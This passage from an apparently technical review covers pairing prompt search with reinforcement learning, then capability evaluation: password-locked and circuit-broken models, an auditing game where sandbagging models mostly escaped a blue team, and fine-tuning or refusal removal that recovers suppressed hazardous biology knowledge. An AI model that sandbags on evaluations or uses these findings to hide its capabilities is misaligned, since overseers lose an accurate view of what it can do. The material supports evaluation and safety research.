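But 24,000 attempts is a fairly short training run. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) usually spent 256 attempts on each update and trained for up to 1,500 updates, whereas 24,000 attempts would have covered about 94. On CodeIO, where the model predicts what a Python function returns, GEPA's prompt raised the same model's score from 22.8% to 30.2%, while reinforcement learning alone reached 41.4%. On HoVer-hard, where the model writes a search query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim, GEPA's prompt raised the score from 2.6% to 10.1%, while reinforcement learning reached 19.7%. These aren't the tasks from the GEPA comparison, but the results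 suggest that prompt search beats reinforcement learning mainly when attempts are scarce.

### Training under a fixed prompt

In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) nearly ran the direct test that the SQL company needs. They searched for a prompt once, then trained the model's weights with that prompt in the input. They compared the trained model with the original model under the same prompt, and with a model trained under a plain prompt.

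The prompt optimizer, MIPROv2, proposes instructions and worked examples and tests combinations of them. Training used a version of GRPO adapted to programs that call the model several times. GRPO compares answers to the same input, but after the first call, two attempts at the same question can give the model different inputs. The adapted version groups calls by position, such as the second search query of every attempt, and gives each call the reward of its whole attempt.

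The three tasks were sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), answering requests without leaking private details to an outside model (PAPILLON), and finding the articles needed to check a claim (HoVer). Each score is an average over three runs.

| Task and model | Plain prompt | Optimized prompt | Trained under plain prompt | Trained under optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
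| Banking77, Llama 3.1 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Banking77, Qwen3 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| PAPILLON, Llama 3.1 | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| PAPILLON, Qwen3 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| HoVer, Llama 3.1 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 |
| HoVer, Qwen3 | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Average | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

Training under the plain prompt scored lower than using the optimized prompt without training in two of the six cases and matched it in a third. Training under the optimized prompt beat using that prompt without training in all six, by 3.4 points on average. If the two were equally good, six wins out of six would happen about one time in 64. The PAPILLON scores varied by four to six points between runs, so neither of the two PAPILLON wins is strong evidence by itself.

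The advantage over training under the plain prompt was smaller, averaging 2.2 points, with one tie and one loss. Most of it came from Llama on HoVer, where training under the plain prompt had gained less than a point. Ziems and colleagues suggest that a weak model produces too few good attempts for training to reward, and that the optimized prompt helps it produce more. This agrees with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which a higher starting success rate leads to a higher final one.

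The prompt search took 1.4 hours on one GPU and training took 18.7 hours on two, so searching first added less than 4% to the GPU time.

A better training method might have mattered more than the prompt. For Qwen on HoVer, a version of the training that grouped whole attempts, used a different loss and was tuned more scored 75.3 with the plain prompt, compared with 71.5 for the combination in the table. Ziems and colleagues didn't try this version with the optimized prompt.

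Tiwari and colleagues tried the same recipe with GEPA and found that searching for a prompt before training made little difference. Searching once and then training scored 41.5% on CodeIO, compared with 41.4% for training alone, and 19.3% on HoVer-hard, compared with 19.7%. Both results were still about ten points above the original model with the prompt. They attribute the similar scores to the model eventually learning what the prompt contains through reinforcement learning. Their CodeIO runs had used about 280,000 attempts when the scores were compared, while the runs by Ziems and colleagues used 36,000. For a company with a small training budget, the shorter runs are probably the better guide.

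### Searching again as the weights change

Fast-Slow Training, which Tiwari and colleagues introduced in May 2026, repeats the prompt search throughout training. The prompts are "fast" because they can change at once, and the weights are "slow". One cycle works like this:

1. GEPA takes questions from the next six training batches and searches for prompts that suit the current weights, starting from the current prompts. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, writes the revisions.
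2. GEPA returns four or eight prompts that do best on different questions.
3. For the next six updates, the model attempts each question eight times, with the attempts split equally among the prompts.
4. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average over all eight attempts at that question and makes the better answers more likely.

Suppose a model attempts a question four times under each of two prompts, and succeeds every time with one and fails every time with the other. If training compared attempts only within each prompt, every attempt's score would equal its group's average, and the model would learn nothing from the question. Comparing all eight attempts together gives the successes an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. On CodeIO with two prompts, comparing across prompts led to 40.65%, and comparing within each prompt led to 39.30%. On HoVer-hard, comparing within each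 prompt did slightly better, so this choice may not matter much in general.

The number of prompts seemed to matter more. After 500 updates on CodeIO, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 39.65%, while Fast-Slow Training scored 41.10% with one prompt and 42.84% with eight. But four prompts did worse than one, and these are small differences between single runs.

Fast-Slow Training helped most where ordinary training had no successes to reward. On a task of finding a path through a graph, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 50 test puzzles with 16 attempts at each. With reinforcement learning alone, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 updates. With Fast-Slow Training, it began to rise after about 50, because the feedback showed where each path went wrong and GEPA could turn that feedback into advice. The model solved only a few puzzles with the early prompts, but those gave training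 enough reward to learn from.

#### Fitted ceilings

To compare runs of different lengths, Tiwari and colleagues fitted a curve to each run's validation scores:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $C$ is the amount of training so far, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount at which the run has made half of its eventual gain. The exponent $B$ controls the shape of the curve, and the ceiling $A$ is the score that the curve approaches as training continues. In the table, the prompt-only figures are measured scores and the others are fitted ceilings, all in percentages.

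| Task | GEPA's prompt alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Fast-Slow Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 30.2 | 43.0 | 47.4 |
| Maths | – | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| HoVer-hard | 10.1 | 17.3 | 25.0 |

On maths, nearly all of the gain came from training the weights, which raised the score from 20.0% to 47.2% without an evolved prompt. The researchers built the starting model specially for this task, and it followed instructions poorly.

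The ceilings are extrapolated from fitted curves, and the models in the experiment may not have reached them. If $B$ is 1 and a run makes half of its eventual gain in 300 updates, it will have made only 77% of that gain after 1,000, and the rest is extrapolation. The result can depend heavily on the run. On HoVer-hard, the gap between the ceilings was 7.7 points in the main experiment but only 2.1 in runs that lasted 300 updates and searched for prompts half as often.

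The measured gaps were also smaller. After 1,100 updates on CodeIO, Fast-Slow Training scored 43.7% and reinforcement learning scored 41.4%. On HoVer-hard, the best Fast-Slow Training checkpoint scored 22.9% and the best reinforcement learning checkpoint scored 19.7%. The 19.7% is above the fitted ceiling of 17.3%, probably because the curve passes through the middle of the noisy scores, while the best checkpoint is chosen for its high score.

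The main training curves show the running maximum, the best score so far at each point. It never falls, even if the model gets worse, and one lucky score raises it permanently. Tiwari and colleagues use these curves to report that Fast-Slow Training matched the peak of reinforcement learning with a third of the updates on CodeIO and HoVer-hard. The stopping rules also differed. Reinforcement learning stopped when it levelled off or reached 1,500 updates, while Fast-Slow Training continued at least until it had matched that peak.

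Using fewer updates doesn't reduce compute by the same proportion, because GEPA makes attempts of its own. These added 18–48% to the number of attempts per update, and each update on CodeIO took twice as long. Fast-Slow Training still matched the peak performance of reinforcement learning with 51% fewer attempts on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and 16% fewer on maths.

#### What stays in the prompt

At equal validation scores, Fast-Slow Training resulted in up to 70% less KL divergence from the original model, probably because the prompt holds some of what the weights would otherwise have to learn. On maths, the divergence was about the same for both methods.

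A model that drifted less seemed better able to learn a new task. After a model had learned maths through reinforcement learning, it was trained on HoVer-hard, and its score dropped to about zero within 40 updates and stayed there. A model that had learned maths through Fast-Slow Training did about as well on HoVer-hard as the original model.

Small drift is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, the model trained on three tasks in turn, with CodeIO second. Ordinary reinforcement learning finished with 20.4% on CodeIO, and adding a penalty for drift gave 20.2%. Optimizing one prompt at the start of each task raised the score to 34.2%, and Fast-Slow Training reached 40.6%.

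A model trained this way performs worse without the prompt it was trained with. On CodeIO it scored 43.1% with that prompt but 25.1% without it, well below the 38.1% from ordinary reinforcement learning. On HoVer-hard it scored 21.2% with its own prompt, 17.9% with one that GEPA had optimized for the original model, and 11.6% with the original prompt. If the SQL company used this method, it would have to deploy the weights and the prompt together.

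#### Ranking prompts with the training attempts

*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) avoids most of the extra attempts by using the same attempts to train the weights and rank the prompts. In each update, the model makes five attempts at each question under each of three prompts.

Average scores from different updates aren't comparable, because the questions and the weights have changed. The method therefore uses only how the three prompts rank within each update. TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, combines these rankings across many updates to estimate each prompt's strength and the uncertainty of that estimate. The method favours prompts whose estimated strength is high or uncertain. After each update, the original model compares successful and failed attempts under the best prompt and makes small edits to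 that prompt.

Combining prompt evolution with reinforcement learning beat either method alone on all four tests. Three of the tests were sets of competition maths problems, where the combination raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score over reinforcement learning alone from 56.3% to 60.6% on AIME 2025, from 50.0% to 52.7% on HMMT 2025, and from 38.8% to 45.1% on BeyondAIME. The fourth test used questions that require a search engine, and gpt-oss-120b scored 34.0% with prompt evolution, 44.2% with reinforcement learning, and 48.6% with the combination. Giving reinforcement learning as much compute as the combination closed little of the gap on HMMT and BeyondAIME.

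These tests were small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a gain of 4.3 points is about one problem, and the search test had 64 questions. Zhang and colleagues ran most configurations once, but the gain on BeyondAIME held when they repeated that experiment with three random seeds.

Some of the advice in the evolved prompts is wrong. One prompt includes a rule about which integers divide every value of a polynomial. The rule is false in general, but it still helped the model solve problems. Because the prompts are readable, a developer can find and correct such an error much more easily than one in the weights.

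### Searching over the whole harness

WHALE, the September 2026 method of Kim and colleagues, also lets the search change the code around the model. The search can rewrite the prompts, reformat what the tools return, allow more turns and change the rule for stopping. WHALE alternates two phases:

- *Training.* The model attempts each question eight times and learns to imitate its own successful attempts.
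- *Harness search.* Claude Opus 4.7 reads earlier attempts and writes three new harnesses per iteration. Each one gets a single attempt at each of 256 training questions, and the harness with the highest score so far becomes the current one.

Training a model on its own successes is a simple form of online reinforcement learning. Up to a scaling factor, the average update is the same as with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, without subtracting a group average.

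In the main experiments, each cycle trained on 60% of the training questions and then ran six iterations of prompt search. The tasks were factual questions with a search tool, AIME problems with a Python interpreter, and chess puzzles. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Method | Search questions | Maths | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness search alone | 38.29 | 0.42 | 19.82 |
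| Training alone | 38.27 | 15.42 | 22.17 |
| Prompt-only control | 35.34 | 17.92 | 25.68 |
| WHALE | 48.34 | 24.79 | 29.83 |

WHALE beat the stronger single method by 7.67 to 10.05 points. One search question was where the husband of Octavie Coudreau was born. The original harness allowed only two turns, and all eight attempts failed. In the example attempt that Kim and colleagues print, the model had found the husband's name and was starting a second search when it ran out of turns. WHALE's harness allowed four turns, listed the articles already found and included an instruction to look for something new each time, and all eight attempts succeeded.

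No prompt could have added those turns. To measure how much the wider search contributed, Kim and colleagues ran a control in which the search could change only the prompts. They describe this control as a version of Fast-Slow Training. It did better than both methods used alone on maths and chess, but worse than both on search questions.

The control differs from the original Fast-Slow Training in ways that probably matter. It used WHALE's own procedures in place of both GEPA and the original reinforcement learning method, and it trained under one prompt at a time instead of four or eight. On search questions, it also trained on about 11,000 questions between prompt searches, while Fast-Slow Training usually trains on 192. Its low score is therefore weak evidence against Fast-Slow Training as Tiwari and colleagues ran it. Still, searching over both prompts and weights did worse here than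 training the weights alone, with the same number of passes through the training questions.

### One long pass or many short ones

Kim and colleagues also tested whether alternating was necessary. They used the full training budget to train the model under the original harness, then the full search budget to look for a new harness. This sequential version scored 43.02% on search questions and 15.63% on maths, compared with 48.34% and 24.79% for the main version of WHALE. WHALE passed the sequential version's scores after 29% as many attempts on search questions and 49% as many on maths. On maths, the long harness search kept improving the score on the 256 training questions but added only one correct answer in 480 test attempts.

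They blame the over-fitting described earlier, since the model had trained for a long time under the old harness and the long search had fitted the new one to its 256 questions. The single pass may also have ended in a local optimum.

In this comparison, Kim and colleagues trained first. They didn't try starting from the best harness, though that would have been natural for search questions, where harness search alone matched training alone with about 6% as many attempts.

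In other experiments, Tiwari and colleagues searched for a prompt once and then trained the model with it. This scored 2.2 points below Fast-Slow Training on CodeIO and 3.6 points below it on HoVer-hard. Giving the initial search as large a budget as Fast-Slow Training uses over 300 updates didn't help. Training first and then optimizing a prompt for the trained model scored 19.3% on HoVer-hard, against 21.2% for Fast-Slow Training in the same test. Zhang and colleagues also found that updating prompts and weights together beat evolving a prompt and then training by 4.3% on AIME 2025.

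Alternation won every comparison, across three research groups and against a single pass in either order. The differences were a few points except in WHALE, where the search could change the whole harness. HoVer-hard's 221 test problems are few for measuring a gap of two or three points.

When Fast-Slow Training searched for prompts every 48 updates instead of every six, its scores fell slightly, from 42.8% to 39.9% on CodeIO and from 22.9% to 20.4% on HoVer-hard. The share of all attempts used for prompt search fell much more, from 41.6% to 6.0%.

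### Phases that are too short

WHALE's phases could also be too short. The table shows the best score for each schedule.

| Passes through the training questions per cycle | Search iterations per cycle | Search questions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 46.63 | 16.67 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 50.09 | 28.33 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 48.84 | 17.92 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 48.34 | 24.79 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 45.93 | 24.79 |
| Patience rule | Patience rule | 52.82 | 26.46 |

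The maths run with the shortest phases is the unstable one described earlier, in which the search accepted a harness that had scored well by luck. Kim and colleagues stopped the run, and the 16.67% in the table is its best score before then.

Such accidents are easy to imagine with one attempt at each of 256 questions. If the model solves a fifth of the questions, a harness's score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Two iterations produce six candidates, and if all six were equally good, the one with the highest score would look about three points better than it is. The best of 18 candidates would look even more inflated, though a longer search also has more chances to find a real improvement large enough to stand out. Retesting the winner on new questions before training under it would address the noise directly.

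Maths seems especially prone to this. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separate the variation in prompts' measured scores into luck and real differences. For $N$ prompts with true success rates $p_n$ on one question, and $M$ attempts with each,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{variance of scores}] = \underbrace{\frac{N-1}{N^2}\sum_n \frac{p_n(1-p_n)}{M}}_{\text{luck}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (p_n - \bar{p})^2}_{\text{real differences}}$$

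where $\bar{p}$ is the average success rate. Take two prompts with true rates of 55% and 45%. With four attempts each, luck contributes 0.031 to the variance and the real difference 0.0025. With 128 attempts each, luck contributes only 0.001, and the better prompt is fairly easy to identify.

Gao and colleagues found that differences between prompts' scores were mostly real on a test of following precise instructions, but mostly due to luck on AIME. GEPA improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the instruction test but not on AIME. Adding more maths questions didn't solve the problem, because different questions favoured different prompts and the differences cancelled out. Searching with only the two AIME questions that best separated the prompts worked better than using all 30.

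Kim and colleagues' patience rule sets the length of each phase. Training runs for at least 0.2 passes through the questions and stops when the average reward over the last 0.2 passes hasn't reached a new high for another 0.2 passes. The harness search runs for at least six iterations, counting the test of the existing harness as the first, and stops after two iterations without a new best score. Both parts of the rule use only training data.

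The rule gave the best result on search questions and the second best on maths. Typical phases lasted 0.24 to 0.29 passes and seven iterations, though some were much longer. These lengths are close to the best fixed schedule, but the rule's minimum lengths are that schedule's settings, so the experiment doesn't show that the rule would find good lengths from a poor starting guess. The rule also counts any improvement, however small, so one lucky harness score can set a record that later candidates fail to beat, ending the search early.

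### Best scores chosen on test data

All the WHALE scores above, including those of the single methods, are the best that each run reached on the *test* questions. The published algorithm returns the pair of weights and harness with the highest test accuracy. To guarantee a result no worse than the prompted baseline, a developer would need to choose the pair on a separate selection set and then test it once.

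Choosing the best-scoring version can inflate the result most on the maths test, which has 60 problems with eight attempts at each. At an accuracy of 25%, the randomness of the answers alone gives a score a standard error of about two points, so the best of twenty equally good versions could look three or four points too high. WHALE's nine-point lead over training alone is probably real, especially since the baseline benefits from the same kind of choice. The difference of less than two points between the patience rule and the best fixed schedule could easily be chance. On search questions, with 5,600 attempts in each test, the inflation would be only about one point.

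### Budgets, models and repeated runs

The table compares the four experiments that combined prompt or harness search with online training. Gains are in percentage points and are calculated from measured scores, not fitted ceilings.

| | Ziems and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Tiwari and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 8 billion | 671 and 120 billion | Mainly 8 billion | 2 and 4 billion |
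| Attempts | 36,000 for training | 150 per update | About 370–600 per update | 382,000 (search) and 720,000 (maths) to reach the best score |
| Test questions | 221 to 500 | 30 on AIME, 64 on search | 221 on HoVer-hard | 700, 60 and 256 |
| Runs per result | 3 | Mostly 1 | No repeats reported | No repeats reported |
| Gain over prompt or harness search alone | 3.4 on average | 14.6 on search | 13.5 on CodeIO, 12.8 on HoVer-hard | 10.0 to 24.4 |
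| Gain over training alone | 2.2 on average | 2.7 to 6.3 | 2.3 on CodeIO, 3.2 on HoVer-hard | 7.7 to 10.1 |

Every combination in the table beat prompt or harness search alone, usually by a wide margin. The gains over training alone were much smaller, and the one group that repeated all its main runs found the smallest average gain. That group shares members with the GEPA and Fast-Slow Training teams, so the results of Zhang and colleagues provide useful separate support.

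Some of the combinations' gain over training alone may come from knowledge that stronger models put into the prompts and harnesses. GPT-5.2 wrote the prompts for Fast-Slow Training, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote WHALE's harnesses. Both are far stronger than the models being trained. But in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the original model edited its own prompts, and the combination still did better than training alone.

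## What a combined search can tell a capability evaluation

The company with the SQL task only needs a system that beats its current one. An evaluator testing a model for dangerous abilities also has to worry about prompts nobody has tried. Once a developer releases the model, thousands of people will write their own, and some may work better than p\*.

Write $p^\dagger$ for the best prompt that any user will ever find for the released model. The evaluator has the score of a fine-tuned copy and wants to know whether

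$$J(\hat\theta, p^*) \ge J(\theta_0, p^\dagger)$$

If the prompted original is among the candidates, the left side is at least $J(\theta_0, p^*)$, apart from noise in the selection. The right side is also at least $J(\theta_0, p^*)$, since users can find p\* too, so the guarantee doesn't determine which side is larger.

Suppose a model solves 35% of a set of hacking challenges with p\*, a copy fine-tuned under p\* solves 42%, and a user later finds a new prompt with which the original model solves 55%. The evaluator's figure of 42% was higher than any known prompt had reached, but it was still 13 points too low. Searching longer for prompts can only partly fix this, because nobody can try them all.

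Fine-tuning might still reach 55% even if nobody knows the prompt, because it can bring out behaviour that no known prompt does. Researchers build models for which they do know $p^\dagger$ to find out how often this happens.

### Models with a password

Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability *hidden* from someone if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but that person doesn't know the prompt. In 2024 they deliberately created hidden capabilities in models they call *password-locked*. They fine-tuned a strong model to give a strong model's answer when the input contained a password and a much weaker model's answer otherwise. In the coding experiments, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to write code like a model one-seventh its size unless the input contained the password.

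The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. They could check the result exactly because they knew how well the model did with the password.

On coding and maths, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole program and is easier to memorize.

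Recovery was worse when the demonstrations were poor. Models trained on answers by Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own performance with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. A similar gap appeared when the task was to explain the mistake in some code, although those demonstrations were correct. The locked model had learned to write explanations differently and probably couldn't imitate the demonstrations well. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers trained on answers from the strong model that the locked model had originally copied.

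Demonstrations from one part of a task usually unlocked the rest. Training on one category of maths problem restored performance on the others, and this often worked even when each category had its own password. Demonstrations from subjects not used in the locking were much less effective.

### Starting from p\* without the password

If the prompt search never finds the password, the locked model still imitates the weak model when given p\*. Suppose it scores 10% with p\* and 60% with the password. Starting fine-tuning from p\* protects only the 10%. A fine-tuned copy that scores 12% passes the comparison with checkpoint 0, but it is still 48 points below what the model can score with the password.

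Training can do much better than this because the skill is still in the weights. It only has to disable the lock, which is a far smaller change than teaching the model to program. One demonstration can't teach a model to code, so a large improvement after one demonstration is good evidence that the model could already code.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied how such a lock works by comparing the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass on, in the locked and unlocked states. When they moved the activations gradually from one state towards the other, accuracy stayed low until they were about 60% of the way, then rose steeply. The lock behaved like a switch that turns a skill off without removing it. Setting a few of these values directly recovered 94–101% of the lost performance in eleven models,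 about as much as fine-tuning did. However, they took the target values from the model while it was using the password, so an evaluator without the password would need other examples of the model doing its best.

Reinforcement learning depends more on the starting prompt, because it can only reward successes that occur. Greenblatt and colleagues tested a simple version that collects 640 answers per round and trains on the best 64, choosing at random among ties. If the locked model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, there is about a one in two chance that the first round contains no correct answers and the model trains on random failures. A better prompt that raised the success rate to one in a hundred would reduce that chance to about one in 600. In their experiments, a lock that imitated a model too weak to solve maths problems slowed this kind of training and sometimes blocked it altogether.

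So p\* can help even when it isn't the password, as long as it makes the hidden behaviour slightly more common. This matters less with good demonstrations, because they supply the successes.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that models that naturally fail to show a capability may not behave like password-locked ones. They had trained the strong behaviour into their models just before locking it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. In small models that they locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. In the chess experiment described earlier, which had no deliberate lock, a gap between two prompt formats remained after fine-tuning.

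### Harder locks

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested its elicitation techniques on ordinary password-locked models and on a tougher kind made with *circuit-breaking*, which trains a model to divert its internal activations away from the hidden skill.

The easier of the two tasks was a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. Prompting recovered the hidden knowledge from both kinds of model. The prompting methods included showing worked examples and writing the opening words of the model's answer for it. Combining methods generally worked better than using one. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, did not work.

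On programming problems, prompting failed to unlock the circuit-broken models. Only changing the weights worked, either by fine-tuning on good solutions or by training the model to stop refusing requests. Fine-tuning worked even though the best prompt would have given an evaluator almost nothing to start from.

Prompting may have succeeded on the multiple-choice test more because the locks were weak than because prompting is effective. A researcher from the original password-locking project objected that these models were much easier to unlock than the earlier ones. The earlier maths model did not improve with worked examples or simple jailbreaks.

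Assessments of steering have since changed. Le and colleagues ran their method on two Mistral models from the benchmark and recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance, but only 44% on a Gemma model. The method failed on the circuit-broken model they built, which kept diverting its activations after each correction. They still regard fine-tuning as the most reliable method that changes the weights. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach and a strong one when a few correct demonstrations are available.

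#### An auditing game

In the studies above, the people doing the unlocking knew that something was hidden. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the safety research organisation FAR.AI removed that advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). *Sandbagging* means performing below one's real ability in a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tasks, and a separate blue team had to work out which ones.

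The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, and correctly classified one of five models. Prompting was a poor way to tell which models were sandbagging, because it raised the scores of some honest models more than it raised the scores of one sandbagger. Even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised an honest model's score.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught one sandbagger but missed the other, partly because it ran out of time to train on the one task where that model was sandbagging. Afterwards, the researchers found that training on a single correct demonstration from a stronger model restored full performance on every task where either model had been sandbagging.

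On a set of hacking challenges, the password raised one model's score by 13 points, while fine-tuning on one demonstration raised it by 36. For an evaluator who wants a ceiling, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate, but such a score no longer measures what prompts could reach. Some of the excess probably came from selection, since the team trained for many passes and kept the one with the highest test score. Fine-tuning can also teach the model new behaviour. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so copying the demonstrated moves won every game.

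The demonstration also sometimes had to come from the task being tested. One sandbagger underperformed broadly, and training it on one task usually improved its scores on the others. The second underperformed only on the hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks left its score there almost unchanged. Training the models to stop refusing requests, which had worked in *The Elicitation Game*, helped neither.

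Both sandbagging models were made from the same Llama model, and Taylor and colleagues think password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own.

### Fine-tuning against unseen prompts

Password experiments test one secret prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, came closer to the evaluator's question by comparing fine-tuning with a range of prompts that were not used in the training. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B and saved copies along the way, giving 65 models. They then attacked each model with five ways of finding prompts and six ways of altering weights or activations, including fine-tuning.

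The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute supplied another prompt attack, which most of the team had no access to. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65.

The table gives percent accuracy for the original model and for the best copy from four of the suppression methods. Random guessing scores about 25%.

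| Suppression method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Where a method had suppressed the knowledge, the best known prompt understated what the weights still contained. For representation rerouting, the prompt reached 28% and tampering reached 66%. Little of that gain can be new learning, because fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 updates, and for six of the eight methods a single update restored more than 25 points. TAR resisted tampering better, but its models often had difficulty writing fluent text.

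The original model shows the opposite pattern. Nothing had been suppressed in it, and it scored 75% with a prompt but at most 71% with any form of tampering. An evaluator who reported only the tampered score would have understated what the model could do. Including the prompted original among the candidates would have fixed this. The comparison slightly favoured the prompts, because Che and colleagues searched for them using questions in the test's own format but fine-tuned mainly on biology papers.

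Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can give a *conservative* estimate of what unseen prompts will achieve, meaning one that errs on the high side. That seems fair for suppressed knowledge, though the estimate failed for five of the 65 models. The failure rate could be quite different elsewhere, because all 65 descend from one small model and many are successive copies from the same run. The study also tested only prompts that somebody had already thought of, though they were new to the training.

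### When elicitation bounds risk

In an analysis for Redwood Research, Clymer breaks the evaluator's problem into two parts. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most a person could get out of a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building tools around it. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates how badly the model might behave if something in its ordinary use brings out an ability it didn't show in testing.

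Human-bounding elicitation mainly means comparing the testers' effort and skill with those of the people who might misuse the model. A team of 100 full-time testers probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might do so, and each tester is probably more skilled. But the team can't match the whole open-source community over several years. Developers can repeat the tests as techniques improve. If the scores rise, a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can respond, but one that has published them can't take the model back.

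Attackers can search for prompts and train on top of them, so an evaluator who runs a combined search imitates attackers more closely than one who only searches for prompts or only trains.

For generalization-bounding elicitation, fine-tuning works only if three conditions hold. A model that underperforms on the test must also underperform on the training examples. This underperformance must raise its training loss or lower its reward. Training must then remove the behaviour. Clymer is fairly optimistic about the last condition, because "don't underperform" is a simple rule that a model might learn from few examples. The experiments with one demonstration support this.

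The other steps can fail in ordinary ways, and the experiments above contain examples of several:

- *The demonstrations are worse than the model's own strategies.* This happened with the Llama 7B answers. It becomes more likely as models overtake the people who write the demonstrations, and human graders may not recognise a better strategy when they see one.
- *There are too few examples.* Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a test like MMLU can need hundreds. Underperformance that occurs on only a few tasks also has little effect on the average loss, so training may leave it in place.
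- *The training data are unlike the test.* Clymer imagines ten dangerous tasks split into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on only one, and that one lands in the test half, training never touches the problem. The narrow sandbagger in the auditing game did almost exactly this.

Evaluators sometimes create this last problem deliberately by keeping the training tasks different from the test, because they want to reveal an ability rather than teach it. Training on tasks closer to the test is more likely to reach the hidden behaviour, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the model already had the ability.

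Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but a model could keep a strategy out of training by never trying it. Clymer suggests telling the model which strategies to try, as a good elicitation prompt does. This works only for strategies someone has thought of. Some abilities, such as learning from a month of experience within one long task, may also be hard to train for.

Stress tests with locked models can't rule out every failure either. Researchers can confirm that elicitation recovers an ability only if they have another way to show that the model has it, such as the password, so they can't build this test for an ability that no known method brings out.

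### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a standard close to Clymer's human-bounding elicitation, under which evaluators should look for the score that a motivated attacker could reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation. It acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible and does not specify how much effort is enough.

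OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss is the clearest public example of fine-tuning a model to test for dangerous capabilities. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computation. They trained the model further with reinforcement learning, giving it a web browser for biology problems and a terminal for hacking challenges. For hacking, they used one set of challenges to decide when to stop training and reserved a harder set for the final score.

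They published the scores before and after training side by side. In biology, much of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so that score did not measure its knowledge. They also reported scores for a version trained only to stop refusing, which is a fairer baseline. On professional-level hacking challenges, the difference training made was within the margin of error.

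They also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger OpenAI model, but this didn't help, even after gpt-oss had reworded the attempts in its own style. None of the extra methods they tried for hacking added more than four points, which makes it less likely that they missed an easy improvement. But the main text doesn't describe a search for the best prompt, and the "before" scores are not scores under p\*. They list their simple tools and scaffolding among the reasons they might have underestimated the model.

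Anthropic's recent biology tests rely on a different kind of extra training. These tests use a *helpful-only* version of each model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic estimates the model's ceiling on each automated biology test by taking the highest score from several snapshots, including a helpful-only one. Taking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result, as it does with checkpoints, but for a safety test this errs on the side of caution. The inflation can also decide a close case. On one virology task, the highest score was 0.802, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable.

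The biology and chemistry section of that card describes no fine-tuning for particular tests. Anthropic's September 2026 list of methods for Claude Mythos 5.1, which includes expert red teaming, trials with human participants and automated tests, doesn't mention any either, so there is no tuned score to compare with a prompted one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that a helpful-only variant was also tested on running a simulated covert influence campaign.

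The Opus 5 card includes one comparison of prompts. On a task of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic ran each model several times with the ordinary instructions and several times with eight graded reports from earlier attempts in its input, and published both sets of results. The second condition also allowed up to 24 hours of tool use instead of two, and twice as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reports.

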